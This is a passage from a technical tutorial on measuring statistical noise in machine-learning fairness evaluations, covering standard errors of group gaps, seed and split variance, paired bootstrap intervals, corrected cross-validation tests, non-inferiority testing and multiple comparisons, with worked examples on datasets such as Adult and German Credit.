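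The number of groups also affects the size of the gap. In Cruz and Hardt's experiment on ACSIncome, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points when they compared four racial groups and 16 when they compared the two largest. When the gap is defined as the largest difference between any two groups, adding groups can increase it but not reduce it, so a model can look fairer in a paper that compares two groups than in one that compares four.

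Accuracy is also a poor measure of the cost when one label is rare. In the bank marketing dataset used in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, 87.3% of clients did not accept the offer. If a model were 90% accurate on this data, random replacement could remove the whole fairness gap by predicting that no one would accept, and accuracy would fall by 2.7 points.

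The choice between plain and balanced accuracy can reverse a ranking. One of the 17 methods in that study changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group until the groups' true-positive rates are close. Its average rank was 2 on balanced accuracy and 11 on plain accuracy. A researcher who sweeps a setting should therefore choose the accuracy measure before looking at any curve, and plot the other one as well.

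## How noisy a fairness gap is on one dataset

Each point on a trade-off curve comes from a finite test set and usually only a few training runs. The same method would have produced a different gap with a different test sample or random seed. Group sizes are enough to calculate the variation from test sampling, but measuring the variation between seeds requires retraining the model.

### The standard error of a gap

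Suppose a test set contains $n$ truly positive members of a group and the model's long-run true-positive rate for people like them is $p$. The measured rate then varies between test sets with variance $p(1-p)/n$. Two groups consist of different people, so their variances add, and the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}.$$

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap.

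A fifth of German Credit is 200 people, including about 40 creditworthy women and 100 creditworthy men. If the model approves 80% of each group, the variance of the gap is 0.16/40 + 0.16/100 = 0.0056. The standard error is then about 7.5 points, and the 95% interval is about ±15 points. If the measured equal-opportunity gap is 10 points in men's favour, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 5 points in women's favour to 25 in men's.

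Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 40 women in the test part. Changing the decision for one woman moves the gap by 2.5 points, and even with an unlimited number of men the interval would be ±12 points. Cross-validation, which rotates the test part until every borrower has been in it once, would raise the counts to about 200 women and 500 men and narrow the interval to ±6.6 points. An interval of ±3 points would need almost 1,400 creditworthy people in each group, but the whole dataset has only 1,000 people.

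The Adult test set of Rivas and Frank has 9,045 people, of whom about 1,890 are high-earning men and 330 are high-earning women. Their ordinary network has a true-positive rate of 65% for men and 57% for women, and the interval on the gap between these rates is about ±6 points. Adult has 45 times as many records as German Credit, but its interval is only about 2.6 times narrower because fewer than 4% of its records are high-earning women.

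### Why accuracy looks steadier

Accuracy is computed from everyone in the test set, but a fairness gap is at least as noisy as the rate for its smallest group. The table shows the same calculation for several measures on the two test sets.

| Test set | Measure | Smallest number of people behind a rate | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Accuracy of 75% | 200 | ±6.0 |
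| German Credit | Equal-opportunity gap, both rates 80% | 40 | ±14.7 |
| Adult | Accuracy of 85% | 9,045 | ±0.7 |
| Adult | Demographic-parity gap, rates of 27% and 9% | about 2,960 | ±1.5 |
| Adult | Equal-opportunity gap, rates of 65% and 57% | about 330 | ±5.7 |

On Adult, the interval for the equal-opportunity gap is eight times as wide as the one for accuracy. The demographic-parity gap is much more precise because it counts all women, not only those with high incomes.

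Errors can also move from one group to another without changing their total. Suppose a retrained German Credit model rejects three creditworthy women whom the first model approved, and approves three creditworthy men whom the first model rejected. Accuracy stays the same, but the approval rate among creditworthy applicants falls by 7.5 points for women and rises by 3 for men, so the gap changes by 10.5 points. Across Rivas and Frank's three runs of ordinary logistic regression, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for balanced accuracy and 4.8 for the equal-opportunity gap.

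### Absolute gaps are biased upward

Many papers report the size of a gap without its direction. Sampling noise raises a signed gap about as often as it lowers it, so the errors cancel on average. Without the sign, a measured gap of −6 points counts as 6, and the errors no longer cancel. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) proves that several common summaries of group differences are too large on average for this reason, and finds the same bias in simulations of all six summaries it examines.

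When the true gap is zero, the measured absolute gap averages about 0.8 standard errors. The standard error on the German Credit test set is 7.5 points, so a model that treats creditworthy men and women exactly alike will typically appear to have a gap of about 6 points. This upward bias shrinks as the true gap grows, as the table shows for the same standard error.

| True gap | Average absolute gap on the test set |
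|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.0 points |
| 5 points | 7.3 points |
| 10 points | 10.6 points |
| 20 points | 20.0 points |

Averaging absolute gaps over many splits does not remove their upward bias. Averaging the signed gaps first and then taking the absolute value reduces it.

The bias also depends on the model's rates, which can make a method look fairer than its baseline when neither has a true gap. If a method makes the German Credit model approve 95% of creditworthy people in both groups instead of 80%, the average absolute gap falls from 6.0 points to 3.3, only because rates near 100% vary less. Heavy smoothing can push a model towards constant predictions, so this could happen in practice.

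Comparing more groups makes the problem worse, because the highest and lowest of many noisy rates lie far apart by chance. If a model approves 80% of every group in the long run and is tested on 1,000 qualified people split into two equal groups, the highest and lowest measured rates differ by 2.0 points on average. The average difference is 6.6 points with five equal groups and 12.3 points with ten.

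Lum and colleagues correct the bias by taking the variance between the groups' rates and subtracting the part due to sampling noise. For two groups, this amounts to subtracting the squared standard error from the squared gap. A measured gap of 10 points on the German Credit test set gives 100 − 56 = 44, or a corrected gap of 6.6 points. A measured gap of 7 points gives a negative number, which Lum and colleagues would set to zero.

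The bootstrap alone does not solve the problem. It draws new test sets at random from the existing one, with replacement, and recalculates the measure on each. Every new test set adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data, so the recalculated differences are too large on average. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 people and no true differences, none of 1,000 ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value. When Lum and colleagues subtracted both sources of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained it.

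They also tried this on Adult with gradient-boosted trees, comparing true-positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. In both comparisons, the ordinary bootstrap intervals excluded zero variation, but the corrected intervals included it. An auditor using the ordinary method would have been confident of a disparity that could have been due to chance.

### What an error bar covers

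The formula above treats the trained model as fixed and covers only the variation from testing it on different people. Retraining adds more variation. The split determines which people the model learns from, and the seed sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training records. In adversarial training, the seed may also set the random starting point of each search for a perturbation. The researcher's choice of settings, such as the noise level or the learning rate, can change with the split. Even the way a computer rounds numbers can alter a few decisions.

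A ± figure in a paper may cover some of these sources and leave out others.

| Source of variation | Formula or bootstrap, one trained model | Several seeds, one split | New split and seed for each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test people | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training people | No | No | Yes |
| Initial weights and data order | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attack starting points in training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random draws at test time, for attacks or smoothing | Yes, if independent for each person | Yes, if each run draws again | Yes |
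| Choice of settings | No | Only if each run repeats the tuning | Only if each run repeats the tuning |
| Numerical settings | No | No | No |

The second column can be the most misleading, because its error bar shrinks with every extra seed while the uncertainty from the choice of test people stays the same. Suppose the gap on German Credit has a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds. With ten seeds on one split, the standard error of the average gap is 4/√10, or 1.3 points. The test set adds a standard error of 7.5 points, so the total is √(7.5² + 1.3²), or 7.6 points, about six times the error from seeds alone.

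Using a new split for each run captures more of the variation, but the splits reuse the same people. A hundred random splits of German Credit still draw on the same 200 or so creditworthy women, so the average gap remains uncertain by about ±6.6 points as an estimate for borrowers in general, even if another hundred splits would barely change it.

For a smoothed model with a cut-off, random draws at test time matter little if there are many noisy copies. With 100,000 copies, the estimated probability has a standard error of at most 0.16 percentage points, so only people very close to the cut-off are likely to get a different decision when the noise changes. With 100 copies, the standard error can be 5 percentage points. If the organisation decides by lottery to keep the guarantee, a researcher can avoid the noise of the draw by calculating the gap from the probabilities.

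Rivas and Frank's final attack, run at test time, uses one random starting point for each person. Trying several starting points and keeping the most harmful result makes an attack stronger, so the number of starting points changes both the expected size of the fairness gap under attack and its noise.

### Different splits

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, ran several fairness methods and ordinary baselines on ten random splits of each of five datasets, training on two thirds of the records each time. The smallest dataset, about a promotion exam for firefighters, has 118 people, which leaves about 39 in each test set. They found that fairness measures varied surprisingly widely between splits. On Adult, the method with perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness by sex also had a large standard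 deviation in its ratio of positive rates, so it might not be the best choice. They recommended reporting results over a moderate number of random splits, because one split appeared not to be enough.

*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) reached a more reassuring conclusion using nearly the same design. Over ten random splits of Adult, again with two thirds of the data used for training, most fairness methods showed low variance in both accuracy and fairness. Results on the other datasets were similar.

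The two findings may differ less than they seem to, because whether a spread is low depends on the size of the difference being measured. A test set with a third of Adult's complete records contains about 560 high-earning women. If the true-positive rate is 60% for both sexes, the equal-opportunity gap on that test set has a standard error of 2.3 points. That is small compared with the 10-point effect of a parity constraint, but large compared with the half-point change in the demographic-parity gap that adversarial training made on clean data. The studies also tested different sets of methods, and some methods may be less stable than others.

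### Data order

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) kept the split fixed to find out which part of the training randomness matters. They trained a network with one hidden layer on ACSIncome 50 times with new initial weights and a new data order, 50 times with only the initial weights changed, and 50 times with only the order changed. For each run they measured average odds, the mean of the absolute gaps between women and men in true-positive and false-positive rates.

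Changing only the data order produced as wide a range of gaps as changing both the order and the initial weights, while changing only the initial weights produced a much narrower range. In runs with the same data order but different initial weights, the gaps rose and fell together from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 in runs with the same initial weights but different orders. The pattern was similar on ACSEmployment and CelebA, and for the demographic-parity and equal-opportunity gaps. The model's F1 score, a measure of overall performance, varied much less.

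Much of this variation comes from small groups. High-earning women were the rarest combination of sex and label in the training data, and the share of them whose prediction changed at least once between epochs was almost twice that of any other combination. Each training update moves the model slightly towards the latest records, which can change the prediction for a person near the decision boundary. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models with different training histories and trained them further on an identical sequence of records. Within about one epoch, the models' fairness gaps were nearly equal.

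The gap in a finished model therefore partly depends on the last records it was trained on. Ganesh and colleagues rearranged the records in one final epoch. One arrangement reduced the gap about as much as established fairness methods did, and another widened it considerably, with little effect on overall performance. A researcher who compares epochs on the test data and reports the one with the smallest gap could get much of the same improvement by luck.

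The same finding also gives a way to estimate the noise without retraining. The spread of gaps over epochs 100 to 300 of a single run closely matched the spread over 200 separate runs, so saving the model after each epoch gives a rough idea of the noise. This estimate covers only the randomness in training, since the split never changed. Dropout, a standard regulariser, weakened the effect of data order somewhat, and smoothing and adversarial training, which the experiments didn't include, might do the same.

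### Retraining and rounding

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how much a new seed changes the decisions about individual people. For each of four tasks, they trained a neural network with two hidden layers using two different seeds, then compared the two resulting networks on the same test records.

| Task | Test records | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 39,133 | 6.0% |
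| Employment | 75,763 | 3.4% |
| Mortgage approval | 69,370 | 3.6% |
| Hospital readmission | 19,938 | 8.0% |

Many of these changes cancelled out within groups. Only six of 60 audit verdicts changed, four about statistical significance and two about whether two groups' rates were close enough to count as equivalent. No gap crossed the 5-point limit that Zhang and Chu used as a pass mark, and no verdict changed under the four-fifths rule, the US threshold for the ratio of two groups' rates. However, individual gaps moved by up to 5.9 points, as much as the improvement reported for many fairness methods. Zhang and Chu retrained each network only once, so their results show that a new seed can matter but give a poor estimate of how much it usually does.

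Their main experiment kept each trained network fixed and varied only the arithmetic. Different ways of rounding intermediate results changed at most 31 decisions per task and moved gaps by at most 0.2 points. Lower-precision number formats, which companies use to make models run faster, changed between 8 and 860 decisions and moved gaps by up to 3.9 points. Retraining changed the measures more than any of these formats did in 21 of 30 comparisons.

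Numerical settings can still decide whether a model passes a fairness limit when its gap is close to that limit. Zhang and Chu used a language model with 24 billion parameters to predict who was employed, and measured the demographic-parity gap between men and women. The gap was 5.7 points in 32-bit arithmetic, which failed the 5-point limit, and 4.2 points in an 8-bit configuration, which passed. But the 8-bit version also predicted employment for 54% of people instead of 45%. When both versions selected the same number of people, the 8-bit gap was 5.4 points, so most of the apparent improvement came from a shift in the effective cut-off.

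These effects are larger in small groups. In the readmission data, two of the racial groups had only 43 and 31 readmissions in the test set, so changing the decision on one of them moved the group's true-positive rate by 2.3 or 3.2 percentage points, respectively.

### How many runs are enough

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, used the spread across seeds to work out how many runs a fairness evaluation needs. They adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different seeds and measured its word error rate, the rate at which its transcripts get words wrong, for different groups of speakers. All six runs started from the same weights, so the seed affected only data order and dropout. When they turned dropout off in four matched runs, 78% of the spread in their main measure remained, which fits Ganesh and colleagues' finding that data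 order matters most.

The six models' error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on recordings similar to the training data, but spread over 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection with more varied speakers. A developer who ran only the first test would have missed the larger differences.

On another test set, Black speakers had the highest error rate of any group, and the six models' error rates for them spanned 4.7 points. The 95% bootstrap interval for one model was 1.8 points wide. More test data narrows such an interval but leaves the spread across seeds unchanged. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval for a ratio of error rates shrank to a ninth of its width, but the standard deviation across seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22.

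They also varied how strongly the model compresses audio. For gender and age, the compression level explained more of the variation than the seed did. More diverse training data reduced the seed's influence on most measures.

To plan a comparison, suppose that the measure has standard deviation $\sigma$ across runs and that the true difference between two methods is $d$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

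$$n=15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs. Ginjala and colleagues' figures match this formula. They looked at the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates and asked how many runs would detect a difference of 0.5 in it. For ethnicity, where the standard deviation was 0.28, the answer was five runs per system. For accent, where it was 1.22, it was 94.

These numbers are rough because the standard deviations come from only six runs. A 95% interval for the variance extends from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate, so the estimate of five runs for ethnicity could be anything from two to about 30. Ginjala and colleagues therefore describe their figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

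By this formula, small differences take many runs to detect on tabular data too. If the equal-opportunity gap on Adult has a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs, as it did for Rivas and Frank's ordinary logistic regression, detecting a true 2-point difference between two methods would take about 90 runs of each. This assumes each method has its own random splits. Running both methods on the same splits and seeds can reduce the number considerably, because much of the variation then affects both alike.

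## Deciding whether a reported gain is within noise

A researcher comparing a perturbation method with its baseline can pair the runs and analyse only the differences, which cancels variation common to both methods. The previous section's estimate of about 90 runs per method to detect a 2-point difference was for unpaired runs. If the paired difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 4.8 for a single gap, about seven independent pairs are enough.

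A comparison on one dataset has five steps:

1. Before any training, choose one fairness gap, one accuracy measure and the largest accuracy loss that will count as small.
2. Draw several random splits. On each split, train both methods with the same seed and choose their settings on validation data.
3. On the test part, compute the reduction in the gap and the loss of accuracy, each as a paired difference. Record each group's own rate as well, to detect levelling down.
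4. Average both differences over the splits and calculate an interval for each that allows for the overlap between splits.
5. Check that the reduction in the gap is distinguishable from zero and that the loss of accuracy is below the limit from step 1.

### The paired bootstrap

A researcher with only one trained model of each kind can still estimate the noise that comes from the test sample. The paired bootstrap resamples people from the test set, keeping both models' predictions for each person, and computes the difference between the two models' gaps. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) resamples separately within each combination of sex and outcome, so every new test set has the same number of women with the disease.

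For rates, a formula gives nearly the same answer. Suppose that, among $n$ qualified members of a group, a share $g$ gain a yes when the method replaces the baseline and a share $l$ lose one. The group's true-positive rate changes by $g-l$, and the variance of that change is

$$\frac{(g+l)-(g-l)^2}{n}.$$

If few decisions change, the variance is small, however noisy the two gaps are on their own.

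Rivas and Frank's test set for Adult has about 1,890 high-earning men and 330 high-earning women. Suppose a method correctly identifies 30 of these women whom the baseline missed, but misses 10 whom the baseline identified. Among the men, it gains 60 correct predictions and loses 70. The true-positive rate rises by 6.1 points for women and falls by 0.5 for men, so the equal-opportunity gap narrows by 6.6 points. The paired 95% interval for this change is ±3.9 points, or 2.7 to 10.5. If we treated the baseline's gap and the method's gap as independent, the interval would be about ±8 points and include zero.

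Like the bootstrap for a single model, this interval doesn't include the variation from retraining, so it cannot show whether the method would help again with another seed. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves. They trained it with and without a penalty on stereotyped associations between words, using five seeds. For each seed, they computed a paired bootstrap interval for the change in the demographic-parity gap on seven articles, by gender and by ethnicity.

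Of these 70 intervals, 13 excluded zero, whereas chance alone would produce three or four. But the articles with such intervals and the direction of the change varied from seed to seed, and the average gap hardly moved. Some pairs of trained models probably did differ, but the penalty had no consistent effect. With the first seed, the penalty seemed to raise the F1 score by 1.4 points, but over all five seeds the score fell by an average of 1.4 points.

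Ginjala and colleagues give a rule for comparing two methods that have each been run only once. If a gap has standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds, the gaps from the two runs should differ by more than $2.77\sigma$ before the difference is treated as more than noise. The factor is 1.96 times $\sqrt2$, where the $\sqrt2$ accounts for noise in both runs.

### Why repeated splits overstate certainty

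Repeating the comparison on new splits captures the variation from retraining, but the splits reuse the same people. With 80/20 splits, any two training sets share on average 80% of their records, and any two test sets share 20%. The results are therefore correlated, but the usual standard error, $s/\sqrt{J}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across the $J$ splits, assumes they are independent.

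If the paired differences from $J$ splits each have variance $v$, and any two have correlation $\rho$, their average has variance $v\,(\rho+(1-\rho)/J)$, which stays above $\rho v$ however many splits there are. The observed variance $s^2$ between the differences is only $v(1-\rho)$ on average, because whatever the splits have in common moves all the differences together. Multiplying $s^2$ by $1/J+\rho/(1-\rho)$ therefore estimates the variance of the average.

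The correlation is hard to estimate. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, replace it with the share of the data in the test part, which gives a simple corrected standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}=s\,\sqrt{\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}.$$

Suppose a method narrows the gap by an average of 4 points over ten 80/20 splits, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 5 points. The usual standard error is 5/√10, or 1.58 points. The multiplier for a 95% interval with ten splits is 2.26, which gives an interval of ±3.6 points, so the gain looks real. The corrected standard error is 5 × √(0.1 + 0.25), or 2.96 points, which widens the interval to ±6.7 points. The true effect could then range from a gap 2.7 points wider to one 10.7 points narrower.

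| Number of 80/20 splits | Uncorrected 95% interval | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±3.6 | ±6.7 |
| 30 | ±1.9 | ±5.4 |
| 100 | ±1.0 | ±5.1 |
| 1,000 | ±0.3 | ±4.9 |

If the standard deviation stays at 5 points, a 4-point gain never becomes significant after the correction, however many splits you run. Without the correction, anyone with enough computing time could make almost any difference significant by adding splits.

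Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction by drawing 500 datasets of 300 records from a large letter-recognition dataset and comparing two simple classifiers on each. The tests were set to reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected it much more often than that, while the corrected test rejected it about 10% of the time or slightly less. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

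The correction can change whether a difference is statistically significant. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 splits, each using a tenth of the data for testing. The average difference is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.040. The p-value is 0.000055 without the correction and 0.091 with it.

Some papers name the correction but apply it wrongly. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) multiplies the usual standard error by $\sqrt{1+n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}}$, which leaves out the number of splits. With the paper's ten splits and a quarter of the data for testing, this factor widens the interval by 15%, whereas the right correction would more than double it. In the example above, the mistake would give ±4.0 instead of ±6.7.

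The correction is approximate because its estimate of the correlation assumes that the result for a test person depends on how many records the model trained on but not on which ones. This assumption can fail for neural networks, so *Beyond Differences* (2026) estimates the correlation from the data. It bootstraps the test people with the predictions held fixed to estimate their share of the variance, and attributes the rest to training. If half of the variance in the example came from training, this method would put the correlation at 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the interval would be ±11.9. The paper describes its estimate as conservative, so the true correlation probably lies between 0.2 and 0.5.

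The correction can also overstate the variance, as *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) shows for some tests based on cross-validation. In those cases, the uncorrected paired test always understates the variance when the results are positively correlated.

Repeated cross-validation uses the same formula, where $J$ is the number of folds times the number of repeats. According to *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of cross-validation variance is unbiased in all cases, so every such test is a compromise.

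### Showing a gain and showing a small loss

To show that a method improves fairness with little loss of accuracy, a researcher first needs a confidence interval for the reduction in the fairness gap that excludes zero. The same kind of test cannot show that the loss of accuracy is small, because a small experiment can miss a real drop. If a non-significant drop counted as no drop, methods tested in smaller experiments would be more likely to appear to preserve accuracy.

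A non-inferiority test assumes that the accuracy loss is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance. The researcher rejects this assumption only if the upper confidence limit of the loss is below the margin. The limit is the average loss plus a multiple of its standard error. With ten splits and 95% confidence, the multiple is 1.83 instead of the 2.26 used for a two-sided interval, because only the upper limit matters.

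Before running any experiments, El Kacemi and colleagues described an F1 loss under 3 points as small. Their five seeds gave changes of +1.4, −2.6, −2.8, −0.8 and −2.4 points. The paper describes performance as unchanged, and the 95% interval for the average loss, −0.8 to 3.6 points, does include zero. But the one-sided upper limit is 3.1 points, so there is not quite enough evidence that the loss is below 3. The interval and the limit also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test cases.

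Showing that a loss is small can take more runs than researchers expect. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, compared two training methods whose scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. An equivalence test, which applies the non-inferiority test in both directions, gave p = 0.33 with a margin of 0.01 and two runs of each method. In simulations based on the observed variance, two runs of each method showed equivalence only about 3% of the time. Even if the methods were truly identical, each would need 12 runs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

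The margin must also be justified. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* chose a margin of 0.005 before the analysis because a smaller difference would not matter in practice, the margin was about a tenth of the effect under study, and it was similar to the standard deviation between seeds. In fairness work, it is useful to compare the margin with the model's advantage over a constant classifier. A margin of 1 point is a tenth of that advantage on Adult but ten times that advantage on ACSMobility.

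A researcher with no obvious margin can report the smallest one that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of claim. For a loss of accuracy, that margin is the upper limit, and readers can decide whether it is small enough.

Suppose a researcher compares three methods with the same baseline on Adult, using ten 80/20 splits and a margin of 1 point of accuracy. The intervals use the Nadeau–Bengio correction. The reduction in the fairness gap has a standard deviation of 3 points for every method, and the accuracy loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 points for method A and 0.3 for the other two.

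| Method | Reduction in gap, with 95% interval | Accuracy loss, with 95% interval | Upper limit of the loss | Fairness gain shown? | Small loss shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 (2.0 to 10.0) | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) | 1.1 | Yes | No |
| B | 6.0 (2.0 to 10.0) | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 3.0 (−1.0 to 7.0) | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.5) | 0.4 | No | Yes |

Only method B supports the full claim, although it is the only one with a statistically significant loss of accuracy. Method A's loss is not significant, but it could plausibly exceed the margin. Method C shows that the loss is small but not that there is a gain.

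Method B's gain should also exceed what random replacement would achieve for the same loss of accuracy. With a gap of 18 points and a 10-point accuracy advantage over the constant classifier, random replacement that lost 0.5 points of accuracy would narrow the gap by 0.9 points. The lower limit of method B's gain is 2.0 points, so it passes this check as well.

The researcher doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because both must succeed. But requiring both makes success less likely. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and their errors are independent, the chance that both succeed is 64%.

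The same reasoning applies to the claim that a model has no important gap. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a model passes only if the whole interval for the gap lies within a fixed tolerance. An ordinary significance test can flag a trivial gap in a very large dataset and miss a serious one in a small dataset.

### Very small groups

When a group has few people, gaps change in large steps, and intervals based on the normal distribution become unreliable. An exact test counts the possible outcomes instead. For a paired comparison within one group, the test uses only the people whose decision changed. If the method makes no difference, each change is equally likely to go either way.

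A German Credit test part contains about 40 creditworthy women. If the method approves five women whom the baseline rejected and rejects none whom it approved, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. With six, it is 0.031. An improvement for women therefore needs at least six changed decisions, or about 15 points of their true-positive rate, to be significant at the 0.05 level. Repeated runs have a similar limit. El Kacemi and colleagues note that with five seeds, a signed-rank test, which compares paired results by rank, cannot give a p-value below 0.0625.

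The bootstrap doesn't help when a subgroup is tiny and all its members get the same prediction. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) audits a model on many subgroups of Adult. One test set contained two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "Other", and the model predicted a low income for both. Their observed rate of positive predictions was zero, so its estimated variance was zero too. Both the bell-curve formula and the bootstrap gave an interval of −20.4 to −19.2 points for the gap between these girls and everyone else, which is far too narrow for a sample of two.

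Their Bayesian alternative treats all rates as equally plausible, updates this with the observed counts, then draws many plausible pairs of rates. The middle 95% of the gaps between them ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points. Ferrara and colleagues use this method when any of the four combinations of group and decision has fewer than 30 people, and the bell-curve formula otherwise. The same approach could handle a paired comparison, using counts of gained, lost and unchanged decisions in each group.

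Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a model rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, for the test to show that the model disadvantages them. The chance that all 35 would be rejected at the overall rate is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%.

Each of these tests applies to the gap in a single model, so comparing the results for two models can mislead. Suppose the baseline has a gap of 16 points and the method has a gap of 13, each with an interval of ±14.7. The baseline's gap is significant and the method's isn't, but a 3-point change on such a small test set is weak evidence of an improvement.

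Someone must also decide what to conclude when the evidence is unclear. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, set a minimum standard that a model must meet for every group. Their optimist's approach accepts the model unless the data show it falls short, while their pessimist's approach rejects it unless the data show it meets the standard.

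Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy and the model is right for 18 of 30 people in a group, or 60%. Its true accuracy for that group is plausibly between about 45% and 75%. An optimist would accept the model because it could meet the standard, while a pessimist would reject it because it hasn't been shown to. A non-inferiority test follows the pessimist's rule, which puts the burden of proof on the method.

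### Power and the smallest detectable gain

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measured how often an audit detects a gap of known size by simulating groups with a true-positive rate of 70%, compared with 85% for nearly everyone else. The audit detected this 15-point gap in 9% of cases when the group had about five people with a positive true label, in 52% with 30 and in 95% with 120. The 9% rate is barely above the 5% expected if there were no gap.

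These counts include only people with a positive label. In Adult, 11% of the women are high earners, so getting 120 of them would require a test set with over 1,000 women.

On German Credit, the same paper audited about 31 subgroups for differences in true-positive rates. After correcting for the number of tests, it found an average of 0.3 significant gaps per split in an ordinary model, compared with 27 among 35 subgroups on COMPAS. A method that reports a smaller gap on German Credit is therefore usually reducing a gap that was already indistinguishable from noise. The paper recommends reporting the smallest detectable effect and treating a non-significant gap in a small group as unresolved.

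The smallest true gain that a paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 standard errors, or slightly more with few splits. In the example with ten splits and a standard deviation of 5 points, that is about 9 points. With unlimited splits it would still be 7 points, so detecting a 4-point gain would take about three times as many people, assuming the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

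### Many settings and many measures

The more comparisons a researcher tests, the more likely at least one will be significant by chance. If a method has no effect on any of ten independent measures, the chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level is 40%. Fairness gaps are usually correlated, which lowers this chance but doesn't eliminate it. Ferrara and colleagues warn that auditors could hide real bias by reporting results selectively, and they recommend reporting every metric tested.

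The simplest way to guard against false positives from testing several measures is to choose one main measure in advance. If several measures matter equally, Holm's procedure limits the chance of any false positive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

| Gap tested | p-value | Threshold | Significant after correction? |
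|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, by sex | 0.004 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Demographic parity, by sex | 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Equal opportunity, by race | 0.030 | 0.0167 | No |
| Demographic parity, by race | 0.040 | 0.0250 | No |
| False-positive rates, by sex | 0.200 | 0.0500 | No |

Without the correction, four of these five invented results would count as significant. Holm's procedure doesn't replace the correction for overlapping splits. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) uses both, with 100 splits and 20 comparisons.

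El Kacemi and colleagues also decided before their experiments that a gain would be practically meaningful only if it reduced the demographic-parity gap by at least 5 points. The average gap did not fall below the baseline's at any of the four penalty strengths they tested, so they had no favourable setting to choose.

Choosing among seeds is as harmful as choosing among settings or measures. The highest and lowest of six runs of the same method differ by 2.5 standard deviations on average. Ginjala and colleagues compared the two most different of their six seeds, but they treated the comparison as a description of the spread and not as a test, because they had picked the pair after seeing the results. If a new method and a baseline were equally fair, and both had the 4.8-point standard deviation of Rivas and Frank's logistic regression, comparing the best of six runs of the new method with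 the baseline's average would produce an apparent gain of about 6 points.

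## Combining results across datasets

Papers that test a method on several datasets often report its average gain or the number of datasets on which it beat the baseline. Either summary can look conclusive when the separate results are not, because datasets differ in how much improvement is possible and how precisely it can be measured.

### Why a plain average misleads

In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary models on 14 datasets, using ten combinations of data split and random seed for each. The table shows six of them. The ± figures are standard deviations over the ten runs.

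| Dataset | Records | Accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting the majority class | Demographic-parity gap by sex, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCensus | 292,550 | 94.9% | 93.7% | 3.6 ± 1.6 |
| Adult | 45,222 | 85.4% | 75.2% | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| ACSIncome | 195,665 | 82.3% | 58.8% | 9.1 ± 0.3 |
| ACSMobility | 80,329 | 76.8% | 76.5% | 0.2 ± 0.2 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 75.4% | 70.0% | 7.4 ± 4.4 |
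| COMPAS | 6,172 | 67.1% | 54.6% | 13.4 ± 2.5 |

A one-percentage-point loss of accuracy would remove most of the model's advantage over a constant classifier on KDDCensus, but only about a twentieth of it on ACSIncome. Averaging across datasets gives the two losses equal weight.

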